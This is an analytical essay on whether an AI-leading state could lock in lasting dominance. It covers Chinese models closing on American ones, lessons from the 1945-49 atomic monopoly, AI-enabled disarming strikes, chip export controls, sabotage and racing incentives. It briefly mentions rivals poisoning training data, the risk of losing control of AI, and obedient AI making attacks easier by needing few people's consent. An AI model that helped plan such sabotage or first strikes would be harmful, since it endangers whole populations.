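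Abiri disputes the view that an AI lead will last, citing how quickly Chinese models have caught up with American ones. On Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gaps narrowed while private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri describes his opponents as expecting a lead to last because data centres cost billions, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and switching models is inconvenient for customers.

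The convergence was real, but these numbers exaggerate it. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. If the ratings were around 1,300, the best American model's win rate against the best Chinese model fell from about 67 percent to about 53 percent. MMLU was nearly saturated by the end of 2024, so the gap on it had to shrink even if the gap on harder tasks did not.

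Abiri's evidence is also consistent with a lead that lasts because it is repeatedly renewed. Epoch found that every model to set a new high on its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese companies kept matching the American models of several months earlier, but by then the Americans had newer ones, so the United States stayed in front for at least three years. If staying in front is enough for dominance, Abiri's figures don't refute the assumption. They do support his view if dominance requires a gap that keeps growing or is large enough to disarm a rival, because the United States led by about seven months over those three years.

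The best reply to Abiri is that followers may not keep catching up once AI does the research. Until recently a follower could make up for fewer chips with clever people, because people did the research on both sides. If automated researchers take over, the leader will have better ones and more computers to run them on, and its lead may compound as the previous section described. Anthropic estimates, in figures cited by Huxiu, that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A rival six months behind, with only its own models, would have had almost no such help in August. The same lag in months would therefore matter far more than before. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

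The reply is plausible but unproven, because the speed-up can spread to the follower. The follower's models should reach Claude's August level some months later, and published weights would give the same help to everyone with enough chips.

The autumn's results look like early support for the reply. Huxiu reports that in a little over a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. But this is only one round of releases, and the round in July seemed to show that China had caught up. A better test would be whether the lag in months keeps growing over several rounds, measured on questions that developers have not seen.

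## Could the leader stop its rivals from catching up?

A leader can stay ahead by out-researching its rivals, as American AI companies have done since 2023, but it can't count on doing so for decades. To make its dominance last, it would need lock-in, some way of keeping its rivals behind for good. The United States could have tried this between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

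### The atomic monopoly

American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded almost nothing. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. President Harry Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but it was an airlift that kept the city supplied.

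The bomb may have made Stalin more careful. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, for example. But his country was in ruins, and he had other reasons to avoid a war.

The United States also tried to lock in its position by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

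Some people proposed war instead. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, as a supporter of preventive nuclear strikes. But Russell mostly wanted to threaten war, rather than start one, to make Moscow accept international control.

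A preventive war would probably not have worked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and about 30 aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers concluded that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

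There were political reasons too. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies nuclear strategy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. In 1950 Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". By then the United States had around 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Truman didn't use this numerical advantage, even though it had grown since the monopoly ended.

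### How the monopoly ended

Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Because two spies supplied the design separately, the Soviets were reassured that it was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first test.

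The stolen design was especially valuable because the Americans and British had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. The Soviets' poor ore made the simpler uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for making plutonium, so the design helped them get around the shortage. They also used the Smyth Report, an official history the Americans published within days of Hiroshima, as a checklist of problems to solve.

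The Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years even without spying. In 1951 it tested an improved bomb of its own design, which suggests that spying saved it perhaps two years.

American forecasts of when this would happen were mostly poor:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When a rival would have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science | September 1944 | In three or four years |
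| Groves | 1945 | In 15 to 20 years |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union had tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, three weeks before the last of these forecasts. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test, but analysts were still working out what it was. The CIA's most probable date was almost four years too late. This error made it easier to put off any decision about preventive war, because a president who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 did not have to decide in 1949.

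### Disarming a nuclear rival

An AI leader today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner claimed, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". For that to be true, the leader would have to eliminate its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the leader is very unlikely to be able to stop its rivals from catching up. He notes that before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to destroy its enemy's cities. With nuclear missiles, a country that has lost every battle can still destroy the winner's cities. A leader could escape this danger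 only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or with an almost perfect defence.

Either would have to succeed almost completely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. If the leader had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 targets, it would have a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

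Fearon adds that the leader could not test its plan under real conditions, so it would have to rely on simulations. The simulations would depend on guesses about hidden forces and about how thousands of pieces of equipment would perform together, so nobody could tell whether an estimated 99 percent chance of success was accurate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula that shows how much depends on that estimate. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *V* the value of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if

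*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success needs a prize worth more than 1,020, while one with a 99 percent chance needs a prize worth only about 20. A leader who thought the chance was 99 percent when it was really 50 percent could make a catastrophic decision.

Finally, Fearon argues that the rival would have cheap countermeasures, many of which need no advanced AI. It could build decoys, add launchers or move missile submarines into a large lake where enemy submarines can't follow. If the leader's missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle in bombs, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that even an attempt to disable a whole arsenal using superintelligence could leave dozens of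 warheads working.

### Several technologies at once

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) replies that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, it might cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then afford several huge projects at once: radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

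Imperfect systems can be surprisingly effective together. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and each stage in the table works independently.

| Measures used | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| First strike destroys 95% | 15 | almost zero |
| Interceptors also stop 95% of the rest | 0.75 | 47% |
| Cyberattacks also prevent 95% of the remaining launches | 0.04 | 96% |

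With a 96 percent chance of success, the attack in the earlier formula would be worthwhile for a prize of about 52, but the leader would have to trust that percentage. If it thought a shared flaw had an even chance of making the whole system fail, its estimated chance of success would fall to 48 percent and the prize would have to be worth about 1,100. Smuggled bombs would also avoid all three stages. Fearon's point about testing therefore still holds despite Pimpale's reply, although their positions are closer than they first appear.

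Pimpale also assumes larger savings than he supports. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold drop he forecasts would only make the two prices equal. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies to estimate the share of intellectual work. Research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so even if AI did all of it for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would have to eliminate most of the production costs too. He does expect some savings there, because many expensive parts are made in small numbers and most of their price pays for design and testing.

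Cheap countermeasures may also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that governments generally need a very long time to modify strategic defence systems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a state without comparable AI. Winter-Levy agrees that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt. He expects rivals to notice oceans full of new sensors, but they might not notice a sudden, large improvement in how well the leader analyses data it already collects.

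### A rival only slightly behind

Pimpale's argument is strongest when a rival's own costs stay high. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the leader would face such a rival. It imagines AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might easily defeat armed forces that use today's AI, but it might not be able to defeat a rival at level 29. The leader might need to be 15 levels ahead to win.

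The length of lead this requires depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI gains a level every two months, 15 levels take two and a half years, far longer than the present American lead. If it gains a level every week, they take less than four months. A very fast intelligence explosion could therefore overcome this objection in theory. But the leader would still have to build and launch its satellites, and by then a follower six months behind could be using similar AI engineers to hide its weapons.

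The follower might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would keep out a determined great power. They say people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months. A thief with enough chips could therefore wipe out even a 15-level advantage within days.

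### Crippling networks

A leader might try to disable a rival's command network instead of finding every weapon. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani consider this perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because AI can't reach a bunker 700 metres underground but might reach the networks that connect that bunker to the missiles.

Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary. Unless the leader also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government, the rival would repair its network and still have its missiles. The rival could also isolate the network more thoroughly and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Such tables, like the one-time pads that ended British reading of Soviet telegrams, would give even a very intelligent attacker no pattern to exploit.

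An attack on command networks could cause a nuclear war. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launches might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. If the leader in AI threatened to cut a rival's communications, the rival would have a strong reason to build missiles that could launch without them.

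Cyberattacks on power stations, banks and factories would be easier and could slow a rival's AI research. But a nuclear-armed government that saw its whole economy shutting down might threaten military retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons.

### Outgrowing the rival

In about half of Sytsma's simulations, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. Fearon uses North Korea to show why wealth might not give the leader control. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has been unable to make it give them up.

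Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction where each side bids by accepting more risk of disaster. A poor government fighting for its survival may accept more risk than a rich one that wants to expand its influence. Growth would still allow the leader to dominate countries without nuclear weapons, attract a rival's allies and pay for the projects that Pimpale describes.

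North Korea has kept its independence, but it has not caught up with the United States. Fast growth might be enough for lasting dominance if that means remaining much richer and better armed than everyone else, but growth alone is not enough if dominance means controlling other great powers, as Bostrom's definition requires.

### Denying chips

Export controls on chips are the only one of these methods that a government has tried at scale. On 7 October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule defined the chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise much the same as the banned versions. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it based R1.

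The US government banned those chips a year later, and Nvidia designed another one for China, the H20. In April 2025 the government blocked the H20 too. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent. A policy that changes this often may still slow a rival, but it can hardly keep one behind permanently.

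The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. China invested heavily in making its own, though it could not buy the machines that print the finest circuits. It could also retaliate, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals required for many electronic and military products. After it restricted their export in 2025, the United States suspended some of its newest controls as part of a truce.

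The controls almost certainly contributed to China's shortage of computing power. Nobody can observe how far behind China's best models would have been without them, so a lag of only about half a year doesn't show that the policy failed.

The atomic monopoly closely parallels this mix of scarce hardware and a short lag. Controlling uranium ore would have delayed the Soviet Union more if Soviet spies had not obtained a design that suited the ore the country had. Similarly, a state with too few chips benefits greatly from stealing or copying methods that use them efficiently, so export controls and secrecy work better together than alone.

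Chip controls could become more powerful if AI takes over AI research, because a country short of chips would then also be short of researchers. But to lock in its lead, the United States would have to maintain the controls, with the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, for as long as China needed to build a complete chip industry. If China built one anyway, only sabotage or war could stop its factories.

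A leader could instead sell chips and keep some control over them. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests that exporters could sell advanced chips only to buyers who meet agreed safety standards, and perhaps switch the chips off remotely if a buyer broke the rules. Crypto AG's owners benefited from hidden control over what they sold, but China is already suspicious of imported chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

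### Sabotage by the followers

Rivals could act before the leader had secured a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a strategic monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival would begin by spying. It might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, before openly attacking cooling and power systems and finally firing missiles at data centres. The leader could build its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

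Even modestly effective sabotage can matter. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps six months, which is about as long as the current American lead in AI. A rival that caused a delay that long while continuing its own work could catch up.

Keeping this up for decades would be much harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let smaller, scattered data centres do work that now needs a huge one. They also expect valuable projects to become more secure, partly because AI can find and repair their weaknesses. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, the rival could only threaten a missile attack on a nuclear power. It would also have to recognize the dangerous project in time, and it might attack the wrong data centre.

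History gives some reason to doubt threats of missile strikes on a rival's data centres. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of these countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's bomb programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but did not attack, even though China had no bomb until 1964. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be far riskier than any of these attacks. Covert sabotage seems quite likely in a serious race, but a standing threat of missile attacks is much less credible.

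### Does racing invite attack?

Katzke and Futerman turn the case for racing against itself. If superintelligence would put every other country at the winner's mercy, then its rivals have good reason to attack before the winner finishes. They call this the "Manhattan Trap". A leader could avoid it in three ways, each with a problem:

1. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake. But then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either.
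2. The leader might hide its progress, which would be very difficult for such a large project.
3. Its rivals might think they could still win. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up, but preventing this espionage gives them more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman think states would therefore do better if they all refrained from racing. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side refrains. A state should refrain if 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one in nine.

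The result depends on how little a lone winner gains. If the winner gained 9 instead of 2, refraining would be the better choice only for a state more than 50 percent confident that the other would refrain too. If the winner gained 11, racing would always be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman score winning so low partly because they include the danger of losing control of the AI. Assuming that the leader can control its AI removes that danger and makes racing more attractive, but the danger of war remains, as does their third concern, that whoever controls the AI could seize power at home.

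The trap also requires rivals to believe that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right, China could fall behind and still be safe from conquest, so it would have little reason to start a war. But governments act on what they believe. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively. These were only games, but they suggest that predictions of lasting dominance could make war more likely. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

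### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive a dangerous period instead of relying entirely on winning. The country would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it neither speeds up nor restricts AI development.

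This conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to leave their data centres open to attack and even to agree not to fortify them. The Cold War offers evidence for both positions. Missile submarines made war less likely because they were hard to destroy, but the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 because a well-defended country might feel safe enough to attack. Fortifying a data centre could likewise make war less likely if it only protects a country's ability to keep up, or more likely if it shelters a project that could disarm others. Outsiders might be unable to tell which kind of project was inside.

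Rideout is more credible than a threat of missile strikes because a state can prepare for it alone and does not have to convince anyone that it would risk a nuclear war. It would also make lock-in harder if followers adopted it too, since they would only need to hold out until they caught up. It is less reassuring if progress is very fast, because defences take years to build and their designers would not know which weapons to expect.

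### Would the leader use its power?

Even a leader that could disarm its rival might choose not to. Lalwani asks how a president would react if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To disarm China, the president would have to believe this and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear strikes.

According to an article in Lawfare, the temptation to attack is stronger. The first country with AGI would know that its advantage might disappear when rivals built their own, so it could have a reason to strike while it was still ahead. The United States had the same reason in the late 1940s and did not act on it, but it also lacked the means to win quickly. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a leader would do if it could disarm a rival with few deaths on either side.

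A leader might use less violent methods, such as tighter embargoes or covert attacks on a rival's laboratories. These are easier to imagine, but they would have to continue indefinitely, through every change of government. A president who abandoned them for four years could give a rival enough time to catch up.

Rivals can't rely on the leader's restraint either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. A promise made today might mean little once the United States had far more to gain by breaking it, and new leaders might take over, or having so much power might change the current ones. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very difficult if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It would be easier in the more realistic case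 where rivals doubt this or expect the advantage to be temporary, because the promise would need to be believable only for a while.

Controllable AGI could also weaken a past restraint on attacking rivals, the need for many people's consent. Truman would have needed bomber crews, generals and a public willing to fight a preventive war. A leader whose AI planned the attack and operated the weapons would need far fewer people to agree, and the AI, by assumption, would follow orders.
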